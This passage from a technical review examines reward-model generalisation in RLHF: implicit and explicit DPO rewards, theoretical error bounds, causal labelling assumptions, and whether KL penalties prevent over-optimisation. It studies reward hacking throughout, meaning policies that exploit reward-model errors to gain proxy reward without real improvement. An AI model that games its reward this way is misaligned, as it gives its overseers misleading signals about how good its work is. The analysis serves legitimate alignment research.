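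A few relevant examples often corrected the problem. For most of the dataset pairs where the researchers tried this, replacing about six of 650 training examples with examples from the test task changed the results completely. But a preference for shorter answers persisted even when 10% of the examples contradicted it. Developers can add such examples only for failures they already know about.

### The implicit reward in directly optimised models

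Developers can also score new answers with the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO, λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), instead of training a separate reward model.

Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit rewards in three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one of three preference datasets and tested it on that dataset and the five others. The two rewards were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the explicit reward was ahead in 52% of the experiments. It was ahead in more than 90% on unfamiliar data, where the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average and up to 7%.

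The datasets differed in both prompts and answers, so the researchers also tested each change separately. To test a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same labellers. To test a shift in responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

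#### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training step affects the score of an answer outside the training data. They assume that the network's hidden representations, the vectors it converts text into, stay fixed.

An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden representation h(x, y) of the prompt and answer by a vector of trained weights. After a step on a comparison in which y_w beat y_l, the score of a new answer y′ to a prompt x′ changes in proportion to

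h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)).

The score rises if the new answer's representation has a larger dot product with the winner's representation than with the loser's. Representations tend to encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the winner also rises, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of individual tokens. Training makes the preferred answer's tokens more likely, which takes probability from other tokens that could have appeared in the same place. Those include synonyms, so training can lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

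For example, suppose a model can give four one-word answers, "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Nope", each with a probability of 25%. The training data favour "Yes" over "No". Training raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers that of "No" by 2, where a logit is the raw number from which the model calculates a token's probability. "Yes" now has a probability of 78% and "No" 1.4%, while "Sure" and "Nope" have each fallen to 10.5%. Because their probabilities have changed by the same factor, "Sure" and "Nope" have equal implicit rewards, even though only "Sure" agrees with the user.

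Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training continues. The DPO loss depends on log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which equals the difference between the two tokens' logits because the normalising term cancels. Training therefore changes only the weights for tokens that appear in the comparisons. An explicit reward model can still rank "Sure" above "Nope" if their representations resemble those of "Yes" and "No".

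With longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than guessing. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained small models to favour agreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Training had raised the implicit models' scores for the original answers in a way that reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. The representations were free to change in this experiment, so the effect does not depend on the proof's assumption that they are fixed.

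#### Is judging harder for a model that also has to write?

Another explanation is that a DPO model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing is often harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new networks, the DPO model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, even though the DPO model never produced a correct route itself.

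This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed. The paper proves that a model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/λ). With δ = 1 and λ = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the trained policy may still do so only once in about 45 million.

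#### Shifts where the implicit reward does better

If this explanation is right, implicit rewards should lose the most accuracy when the wording changes, and not necessarily when the subject does. Razin and colleagues checked this with the six models from their paraphrasing test.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
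| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Maths, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, different benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The clearest support comes from the reward models trained on maths. On a different maths benchmark, the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the explicit reward's accuracy did not fall. After training on chat, however, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the explicit one on maths and code. The theory allows for this second result but does not explain it. The second result also qualifies the finding from Lin and colleagues, whose experiments concentrated on chat, instruction-following and summarisation.

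### When the size of the score is unreliable

Accuracy also doesn't measure errors in the size of a score. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor generalisation to scores that become too extreme.

An explicit reward model's score is the norm (length) of the hidden representation times the norm of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In one set of experiments, the norm of the weight vector stayed close to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the winning and losing answers' scores grows, and training widened this gap partly by increasing the norms of the hidden representations. The distances between the representations of winning and losing answers became larger and more variable, with a growing tail of very large values. If an unfamiliar answer's representation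 points in the same direction as another answer's but is three times as long, it gets three times the score.

They add a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, the group of comparisons processed together. They report that this narrowed the spread of norms and kept it similar across familiar and unfamiliar data. The penalty does not limit the spread directly, since a batch with scores of +10 and −10 has an average of zero and is not penalised. The results therefore show that the penalty helps, but they are weaker evidence that the spread of norms was the cause.

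To separate prompt shift from response shift, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback answers from 17 language models and tested them on four sets, which paired familiar or new prompts with answers from the same 17 models or from four others. A gold reward model supplied the preferences. Training with the penalty beat ordinary training on all four sets. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and better training data, the penalty also raised accuracy by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and differences in style.

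Hong and colleagues use "over-optimisation" for something closer to overfitting, where a reward model's accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls on unfamiliar data.

### From fixed tests to a policy that searches for errors

Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training must generalise well in the worst case, not only on average, because optimisation favours answers it overrates even when they are rare.

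The finding about overconfidence is especially relevant because a policy moves away from the reference gradually, so mild shifts come first. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 2.2 points above another, which implies 90% confidence, but such answers win only 70% of the time. The correct gap would be 0.85 points. At λ = 0.5, the extra 1.35 points multiply the odds of the overrated answer relative to the other by about 15 in the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem. LeVine and colleagues found good calibration on heavily damaged text, but that gives little protection against larger shifts, because it is an average over random damage and a policy would favour the answers that the reward model still overrates.

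Their method for detecting unfamiliar inputs has the same problem. It treats a pair of answers as unfamiliar when both scores are low, so it would treat the high-scoring answers of an over-optimised policy as familiar. On translated answers it had an AUROC of 73%, meaning that it rated a random translated pair as less familiar than a random English one 73% of the time.

An over-optimised policy's answers can still be unusual in other ways. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared answers by their position in a reward model's internal representation. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further from the starting model's answers than ordinary RLHF answers did. Optimisation had therefore created its own response shift, and a test set written by other models may not include similar answers.

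Fixed tests can also overstate how much a reward model's errors matter. A reward model that misjudges French answers does little harm to a policy that keeps writing in English, unless some French answers get very high scores.

Lin and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by optimising a policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, then ran two rounds in which it wrote new answers, a reward model labelled them, and the policy was trained on the labels. The prompts were also new, so both prompts and answers differed from the reward model's training data. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 10.1% before these rounds to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

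Mao and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with their reward models, which shows whether the benefit persists under stronger selection. The table shows length-corrected win rates on the same kind of benchmark.

| Reward model | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.2% | 35.8% |
| Prioritised data | 38.5% | 44.7% |

The advantage grew from 5.3 to 8.9 points, which is consistent with the ordinary reward model's errors mattering more under stronger optimisation. But choosing the best of 32 answers moves the output distribution only about 2.5 nats from the reference policy, and neither curve had started to fall.

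When Hong and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, their penalty brought the policies closer to the gold reward model's preferences. In a larger experiment, it raised the win rate by 7% and made answers 40% shorter, so the ordinary reward model had probably been rewarding unnecessary length.

In these experiments, reward models that did better on unfamiliar data also produced better policies. None of the three studies measured how much further a policy could be optimised before quality began to fall. Accuracy on a fixed test may not predict that point well, because reward models that give similar scores on test data can still score an optimised policy's answers differently.

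## What does theory say about how a reward model generalises?

In theory, a reward model can score an unfamiliar answer reliably only if the training comparisons contain enough information about that answer's features. Researchers have proved bounds on how fast the errors shrink as the number of comparisons grows, but each proof relies on an assumption about how scores carry over from one answer to another. Most of these bounds are too loose to be useful for a real language model.

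### Rewards that are linear in known features

The simplest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt and answer, and θ is a list of weights. This fits a reward model in which developers train only the last layer and the pretrained network supplies the features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case, assuming that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

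Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed labels most probable. With n comparisons, the typical error in the predicted score gaps is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/γ) · √(d/n),

where 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest possible gap between two scores. The estimate therefore converges to the true gaps, but only on pairs like those in the data.

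Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy optimised on this estimate can still fail, however large n is. Their counterexample has four answers (this description omits a third feature, which is always zero).

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 and 0.1. Labellers compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once, and only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight. B has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If B wins, the estimated first weight is positive, so A scores above D and B scores above C. A policy that maximises the learned reward then outputs A or B, which are worse than D by at least 1.0. Comparing A with B more times does not reduce the 27% chance of this error.

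The data cover answer D well even though it appears in no comparison. D differs from C in exactly the way that A differs from B, so comparing A with B shows how D compares with C. In a linear model, coverage depends on differences between features, so a reward model can learn about an answer that nobody has judged.

### Pessimism

Pessimism means judging each option by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, instead of by the best estimate. Zhu and colleagues construct a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set, measured relative to a reference answer.

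For example, suppose labellers compare each of two answers, E and F, with a standard answer whose score is zero. The estimated score of each is the logarithm of the ratio of its wins to its losses.

| Answer | Comparisons | Wins | Estimated score | Standard error | Estimate minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1,000 | 700 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| F | 5 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.12 | −0.85 |

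Maximum likelihood favours F, and pessimism favours E. An answer no better than the standard one has a 19% chance of winning at least four of its five comparisons. With 20 such answers, the chance that at least one does so is 98%. A policy that searches many rarely judged answers for the highest score will therefore almost certainly find one that scored well by luck.

Pessimism can lead to a worse choice, because F may really be better. Zhu and colleagues guarantee that the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. If the data cover the best policy's answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The data need not cover bad answers, since the method avoids answers whose reward is uncertain. In the four-answer example, the uncertainty about D shrinks as n grows while the uncertainty about A and B does not, so the pessimistic policy eventually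 chooses D.

This result is more useful for choosing which comparisons to collect than for estimating how many are needed. Suppose a reward model has 4,096 features and its scores range from −3 to 3. Gaps then reach 6, and 1/γ is about 405. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, the bound guarantees a typical error below one point only with about 670 million comparisons. For nonlinear rewards, the bound includes a term that does not shrink as n grows, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

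Their experiments used simulated data. The confidence set is hard to compute for neural networks, so they suggest heuristic substitutes. They see the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point as one form of pessimism. This penalty is only a rough substitute, because it depends on how likely the reference policy was to give an answer, not on how many comparisons are relevant to that answer.

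### When preferences do not fit a single score

These guarantees assume that every answer has a score that explains people's choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when no such scores exist, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss brings the predicted preferences as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Predictions for rare pairs then follow from the scores that best fit the common ones.

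For example, suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. If the data contain only comparisons of B with C and C with A, the fitted scores place B one point above C and C one point above A. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer B to A 88% of the time, although they actually prefer A. More labels for the same two pairs would make this prediction more precise without correcting it.

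A model that predicts each preference separately, without scoring the answers, could represent this cycle. However, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses a toy example to illustrate a drawback when real scores do exist. A reward model uses every comparison involving an answer to estimate that answer's score, whereas an unrestricted preference model learns about each pair only from that pair's labels. With the same number of labels, the unrestricted model can therefore have a looser limit on the errors that optimisation might exploit.

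Pukdee and colleagues also show that reward models learn faster when the differences between answers are large and when the comparisons connect the answers well. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, the labels alone do not determine how the groups compare.

### The induced Bayesian network

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, built a theory around such chains. In their account, developers first encode people's preferences in a reward model, using a limited set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then decodes the reward model into a probability distribution over answers. The aim is to match the distribution of an idealised human, whose probability of giving an answer rises exponentially with its quality. They prove that the policy approaches this distribution if the uncertainty about the score gap between every pair of answers shrinks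 to zero and the optimisation, which includes a bonus for varied answers, is exact.

To analyse that uncertainty, they draw a network, the induced Bayesian network, whose nodes are all the possible answers to a prompt. It has two kinds of edges:

- A comparison edge joins two answers that a labeller has compared.
- A similarity edge joins two answers whose scores are related before anyone labels them, because the pretrained model represents them in similar ways.

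Each edge estimates the difference between two answers' scores, with some variance. To estimate the gap between two answers that nobody has compared, one adds up the differences along a path between them, and the variances add up too. Suppose P is similar to A, a labeller compared A with B, and B is similar to Q. If each similarity edge has a variance of 0.5 and the comparison has a variance of 3.3, the estimated gap between P and Q has a variance of 4.3. A path with two comparisons and three similarity edges would have a variance of 8.1.

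Qiu and colleagues define the inference distance between two answers as the variance of the best path, and use it to approximate the reward model's uncertainty. This approximation leaves out the information from other paths. For example, combining two independent paths that each have a variance of 4.3 would give an estimate with a variance of 2.15.

#### Comparing answers that share a beginning

We can see how the inference distance depends on the data by dividing all the answers into clusters of similar ones. A path uses comparisons to jump between clusters and similarity edges to move within them. With smaller clusters, each move within a cluster adds less to the distance, but the path needs more jumps. For diverse tasks, the best compromise with n random comparisons is about n/log n clusters, and a typical path then makes about log n / log log n jumps. When the model writes every answer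 independently, each jump usually lands on an answer that appears in no other comparison, so the path has to cross part of the cluster to reach the next comparison.

Qiu and colleagues instead generate the answers as a tree. The model writes a beginning, continues it in several ways, and branches again further on. Labellers compare answers from this limited set, so the same answer can appear in several comparisons, and answers with a shared beginning are already similar. Moving from one comparison to the next therefore adds less uncertainty. The bound for trees has larger clusters but omits the factor of log n / log log n.

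How much this helps depends on the task. Suppose the variance within clusters falls in proportion to M^(−α), where M is the number of clusters and α is between 0 and 1. The bound for independent answers is then larger than the bound for trees by a factor of

(log n)^(1−α) / log log n.

As α approaches zero, this factor approaches log n / log log n, the largest reduction in uncertainty that Qiu and colleagues give. For 20,000 comparisons, that maximum is 4.3, but the factor is only 1.4 at α = 0.5 and falls below 1 when α exceeds about 0.64. These figures leave out the theory's unspecified constants.

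The advantage also requires the similarity edges to keep some minimum variance, a condition Qiu and colleagues associate with limited data. If that variance shrinks towards zero, independent answers have the better bound. For less diverse tasks, the two bounds are the same. Since both are upper bounds, a smaller one suggests less uncertainty but does not prove it.

#### The test on language models

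Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter models, with about 20,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. Policies trained with PPO on the tree-based reward models beat those trained on ordinary ones 74% of the time in conversation, 63% in maths and 58% in summarising dialogues, an average of 65%. GPT-4 both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so some of the gain could reflect GPT-4's preferences. But the maths policy also solved 51% of problems, compared with 43% for the policy trained on an ordinary reward model and 36% before PPO.

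They also fine-tuned a model on the best of N answers, for N from 4 to 512. Its win rate kept rising with N when the tree-based reward model chose the answers, but barely changed when the ordinary one did. This suggests the tree-based model remained useful under stronger selection.

The experiments support the method more than the explanation for why it works. When GPT-4 labelled tree-based answers, it was given their shared beginning as context, so the two datasets differed both in what GPT-4 judged and in how the comparisons were connected. The researchers did not measure α or the variance of the edges.

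### From one prompt to many

The network covers only a single prompt. Qiu and colleagues say the approach extends "seamlessly" to varied prompts, but the extension requires a further assumption about how scores carry over from one prompt to another. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so any path between prompts has to use similarity edges.

Suppose labellers compared answers A and B for one prompt, and the reward model must now compare the corresponding answers A′ and B′ for a new prompt. The path runs from A′ to A to B to B′, so it crosses between the prompts twice. Because comparisons do not fix the zero point for each prompt, all the scores for one prompt may be higher than those for the other by an unknown constant. This constant cancels over the two crossings and does not affect the gap between A′ and B′. However, the network treats the edges as independent and counts the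 constant's variance both times. If that variance is 9, the network adds 18 to the variance of the gap. A version for many prompts would need to relate score gaps to one another instead of individual scores.

Aouad and colleagues account for many prompts in their law for dataset size with a single parameter, the fraction of answers relevant to each prompt. This parameter does not identify which prompts resemble each other.

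The rates Qiu and colleagues derive are also averages over pairs of answers, so they are little guide to the error on the overrated answers that an optimised policy favours. Similarity edges can also be misleading for these answers. If the pretrained model represents confident wrong answers much like confident right ones, a path between them may have low variance and still give the wrong reward gap.

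### Bounds for new prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, asked how well a policy trained on one set of prompts performs on new ones. Their proof uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one training prompt is replaced. If no single prompt has much effect on that result, performance on the training prompts is a good guide to performance on others.

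One theoretical result assumes that the true reward is linear and that the n training prompts cover almost all the features that new prompts can involve, with the uncovered part shrinking at least as fast as 1/n. The bound on the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it.

The theorem depends heavily on the coverage assumption, which rules out new prompts with features unlike those in training. Li and colleagues also assume that training uses the true reward, so their policy has no reward-model errors to exploit. The theorem therefore applies to how RLHF generalises to new prompts, not to over-optimisation.

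For stochastic gradient ascent, the closest of their methods to practical training, the bound has an extra term proportional to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of training steps. Making that term as small as 1/√n takes n⁴ steps, or about 10¹⁸ for the 31,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT. Li and colleagues checked the predicted trends in simulations with 24 and 32 features but did not test a language model.

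### Bounds for a changing policy

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow for errors in the reward model. The objective that developers measure is the average proxy reward minus an estimated KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the difference between this measured objective and the same objective calculated exactly with the true reward. The bound is the sum of three errors.

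**Sampling error.** Developers test the policy on n prompts with K answers each. With probability 1 − δ, the resulting error is at most

(1 + 2λτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))).

Developers estimate KL divergence by averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over sampled answers. Rare extreme values make this estimate noisy, so developers clip each value to between −τ and τ. With 1,000 prompts, four answers to each, λ = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.14. More answers to the same prompts reduce only the second square root, so for a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer is to a different prompt.

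**KL-clipping error.** Clipping changes the KL penalty, which introduces an error of at most λ times the average amount that clipping removes. Sampling more answers does not reduce this error. Raising the cap τ reduces it but increases the sampling error. In the example above, the bound is lowest when τ clips about 14% of the answers.

**Reward-shift error.** The policy's answers differ from those used to train the reward model. Tang and colleagues bound the resulting error by

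C · √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution).

The coverage coefficient C measures how much more common some prompts and answers have become than they were in the training distribution. It is calculated by dividing each prompt–answer pair's new probability by its probability in the training distribution, squaring the ratio, averaging over the training distribution and taking the square root. C equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Some researchers penalise this divergence in training instead of KL divergence.

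C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. If coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of the prompts in use, and nothing else changes, the prompt factor is 1.35. Best-of-100 sampling from the policy that generated the training answers gives an answer factor of 7.1. Even moderate optimisation can therefore loosen the bound more than a tenfold increase in the share of one type of prompt does.

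In the earlier example with three answers, at λ = 0.1, C is 4.7 and the root-mean-square error of the proxy is 0.27. The bound on the reward-shift error is therefore 1.25, while the actual gap between proxy and true reward is 0.30. A bound above 1 is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound for best-of-n reaches 1 at about n = 200, or a KL divergence of 4.3 nats.

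Reinforcement learning usually goes much further. C is at least exp(KL/2) if the prompts stay the same and the reference policy wrote the training answers. One of the summarisation policies trained by Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of 19 nats, which would make C at least 13,000. Developers could not calculate the bound exactly in any case, because it depends on the reward model's error relative to the true reward, which they cannot determine from pairwise labels.

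Tang and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons closer to the policy's current answers, which would lower C, but they don't derive a rule for how many to collect. They report no experiments in the main text on this approach or on the recommended cap.

### The causal account

A reward model can learn the wrong preferences even from a large dataset with good coverage if different kinds of people judge different kinds of answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) models labelling like a medical trial, with the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the labeller's choice as the outcome. The reward model then has to predict what the labeller would have chosen given a different prompt or different answers.

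They state three assumptions under which observed preferences reveal these hypothetical ones:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the labeller's actual preference for the answers shown.
- **Unconfoundedness:** no hidden factor affects both which texts a labeller sees and which they prefer.
- **Positivity:** every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness can fail when users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts write 80% of the specialised questions in the training data and choose the technical answer 80% of the time, while other users choose it 30% of the time. The technical answer then wins 70% of these comparisons. If experts later ask only 10% of such questions, the people asking them would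 prefer the technical answer just 35% of the time, so the reward model favours the answer that most of them would reject. Developers can correct for this by recording who the labellers are, or avoid it by assigning prompts to labellers at random. With random assignment, the reward model still averages over people with different preferences.

Positivity cannot hold in practice for whole texts, because any dataset is missing nearly all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about hidden features such as topic, correctness and length. Latent sufficiency requires these features to contain everything that affects the reward, and latent positivity requires every combination of them to have some chance of appearing. If both hold, a reward model can use past comparisons to judge answers to a new prompt that share the same features, even if the words are entirely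 different.

Latent positivity fails when two features always occur together, for example if every long answer in the data is also informative. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but a few chosen to separate the two features could, which is consistent with the results from Clymer and colleagues.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report experiments on real data in which ordinary reward models failed when these assumptions did not hold, and causal methods were more robust. But developers cannot confirm from the comparisons alone that they have identified every relevant feature or hidden difference between labellers. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests sensitivity analysis, which tests how far conclusions change when an assumption fails, and partial identification, which gives a range of values consistent with the data instead of a single estimate.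 Using the bottom of that range would protect a pessimistic policy against confounded labels as well as scarce ones.

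## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point prevent over-optimisation?

If true reward is bounded, a policy that stays very close to the reference policy can't get much worse or much better. A strong KL penalty can keep the policy that close, but it may fail if the reward model makes rare, enormous errors. At the distances typical of RLHF, a KL penalty doesn't guarantee better answers, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether it does more than stopping training early. Penalties based on other divergences have stronger guarantees, but those also weaken quickly as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

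### The case for the penalty

The main argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on, where the scores should be most reliable. The penalty can help even when the reward is very crude. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded policies only for length, the answers were better with the penalty than without it.

A small divergence also limits the possible damage. If true reward runs from 0 to 1 and the policy is K nats from the reference, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average true reward has changed by at most √(K/2). At 0.02 nats, it can fall by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, so the bound allows any change. The three summarisation policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained with different penalties had divergences of 3.8 to 19.0 nats. At such distances, a policy is safe only if the reward model is accurate on the answers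 the policy moves towards.

### Does the penalty do more than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of the penalty weight λ. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold reward there was the same as in a run without a penalty at the same divergence. On this evidence, a developer could get equally good answers by dropping the penalty and stopping training sooner.

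In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. This makes sense if the penalty discourages changes that don't affect the proxy reward, because more of the policy's divergence then comes from changes that raise it.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without a KL penalty were also still somewhat restrained, because PPO implicitly penalises the distance between the new policy and a recent version of itself. This implicit penalty slows the drift from the starting point and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

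A later experiment suggests that the penalty can do more than imitate early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. If the penalty only imitated early stopping, it should have added little to these runs.

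The two results may be compatible. Ackermann and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch of answers, which removes PPO's implicit penalty, so the explicit penalty may have had a larger effect. They also searched for the best λ, which could only help the runs with a penalty, and they did not compare policies at equal divergence.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues worked out the largest possible gain in the reward being optimised. For the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem,

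gain in average reward = λ · (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)).

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which treats the two policies symmetrically. The proof starts from the exact solution, for which log(π/π_ref) equals reward/λ minus log Z(x). Averaging this over the new policy's answers gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), and averaging it over the reference policy's answers gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z(x), so the sum of the two divergences equals the gain divided by λ.

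In the earlier example with three answers, the two divergences at λ = 0.1 are 2.07 and 1.40 nats. Their sum times 0.1 is 0.35, which is the rise in proxy reward from 0.51 to 0.86. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the rise is σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence, so the square-root law is exact.

Varying λ traces a frontier of the highest average reward achievable at each KL divergence. Developers can estimate this frontier before any training by sampling answers from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(reward/λ). Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated it for a 1-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model giving safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to the frontier throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO were substantially below it at every divergence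 tested, even though the researchers tuned them extensively and reported the best runs.

At the far end, best-of-n matches the frontier partly because of how the researchers estimated it. They used 10,000 answers per prompt, so the estimate can't exceed the reward of the best of those answers, and best-of-10,000 sampling also returns the best of 10,000. It is harder to attribute the trained policies' shortfall to the estimation method, because a better estimate could only raise the frontier at that end and widen the gap.

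A policy on the frontier can still be over-optimised. The three-answer policy at λ = 0.1 is exactly on the frontier for its proxy, but its true reward has fallen from 0.743 to 0.557. A better optimiser would get more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did this in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it did not improve the gold reward.

### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X, and consider how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. An error is heavy-tailed if Pr(X > t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−st) with s > 0 as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

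They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average proxy reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen level. Suppose the true reward is always near zero and the error has Pr(X > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, so the average proxy reward is about 2. Answers with errors above 10,000 have a total probability of one in 100 million. Now raise that probability to 0.001, and scale down all the other answers slightly to compensate. The divergence is

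0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

Each favoured answer scores at least 10,000, so together they add at least 10 to the average proxy reward. If their relative probabilities stay the same, they score 20,000 on average and add about 20.

The same gain requires less divergence when it comes from larger errors. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.00001 also adds about 20 to the average, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The general proof gives rewards above t a probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero. With a light tail such as Pr(X > t) = e^(−t), adding 20 to the average would require a divergence of at least 17 nats.

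Increasing λ does not help when the reward is heavy-tailed, because some policy will still have a high enough proxy reward to offset the divergence penalty. The average of exp(reward/λ) is infinite at every λ, so Z(x) is infinite and the penalised problem has no best policy.

The proof for reward distributions also applies to language models because adding a token to a text has a predictable result and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof holds even if the error depends on the true reward.

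"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve true reward. In the example, 99.9% of answers are distributed as before. If true reward is light-tailed, then as the divergence shrinks and the proxy reward grows without limit, average true reward must either approach the reference policy's or end up lower. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, which leaves room for true reward to improve.

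They consider failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust λ to hold it at a target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. When the divergence is fixed, it can make rare exploits more extreme by giving up quality. Limiting the reward removes the incentive to do this. If no score could exceed 100, giving a probability of 0.001 to the highest-scoring answers would add at most 0.1 to the average.

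#### Light tails and independence

The outcome reverses if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The optimal policy's average true reward then grows without limit as λ approaches zero. In this policy, the error multiplies each answer's weight by exp(X/λ). When the error is independent of the true reward and the averages are finite, this factor has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as if the policy had been optimised for it directly at the same λ. The error adds KL divergence but doesn't reduce the average true reward.

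Kwa and colleagues prove a similar contrast for optimisation that keeps only answers with a proxy reward above some threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to its starting value, because an extremely high score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

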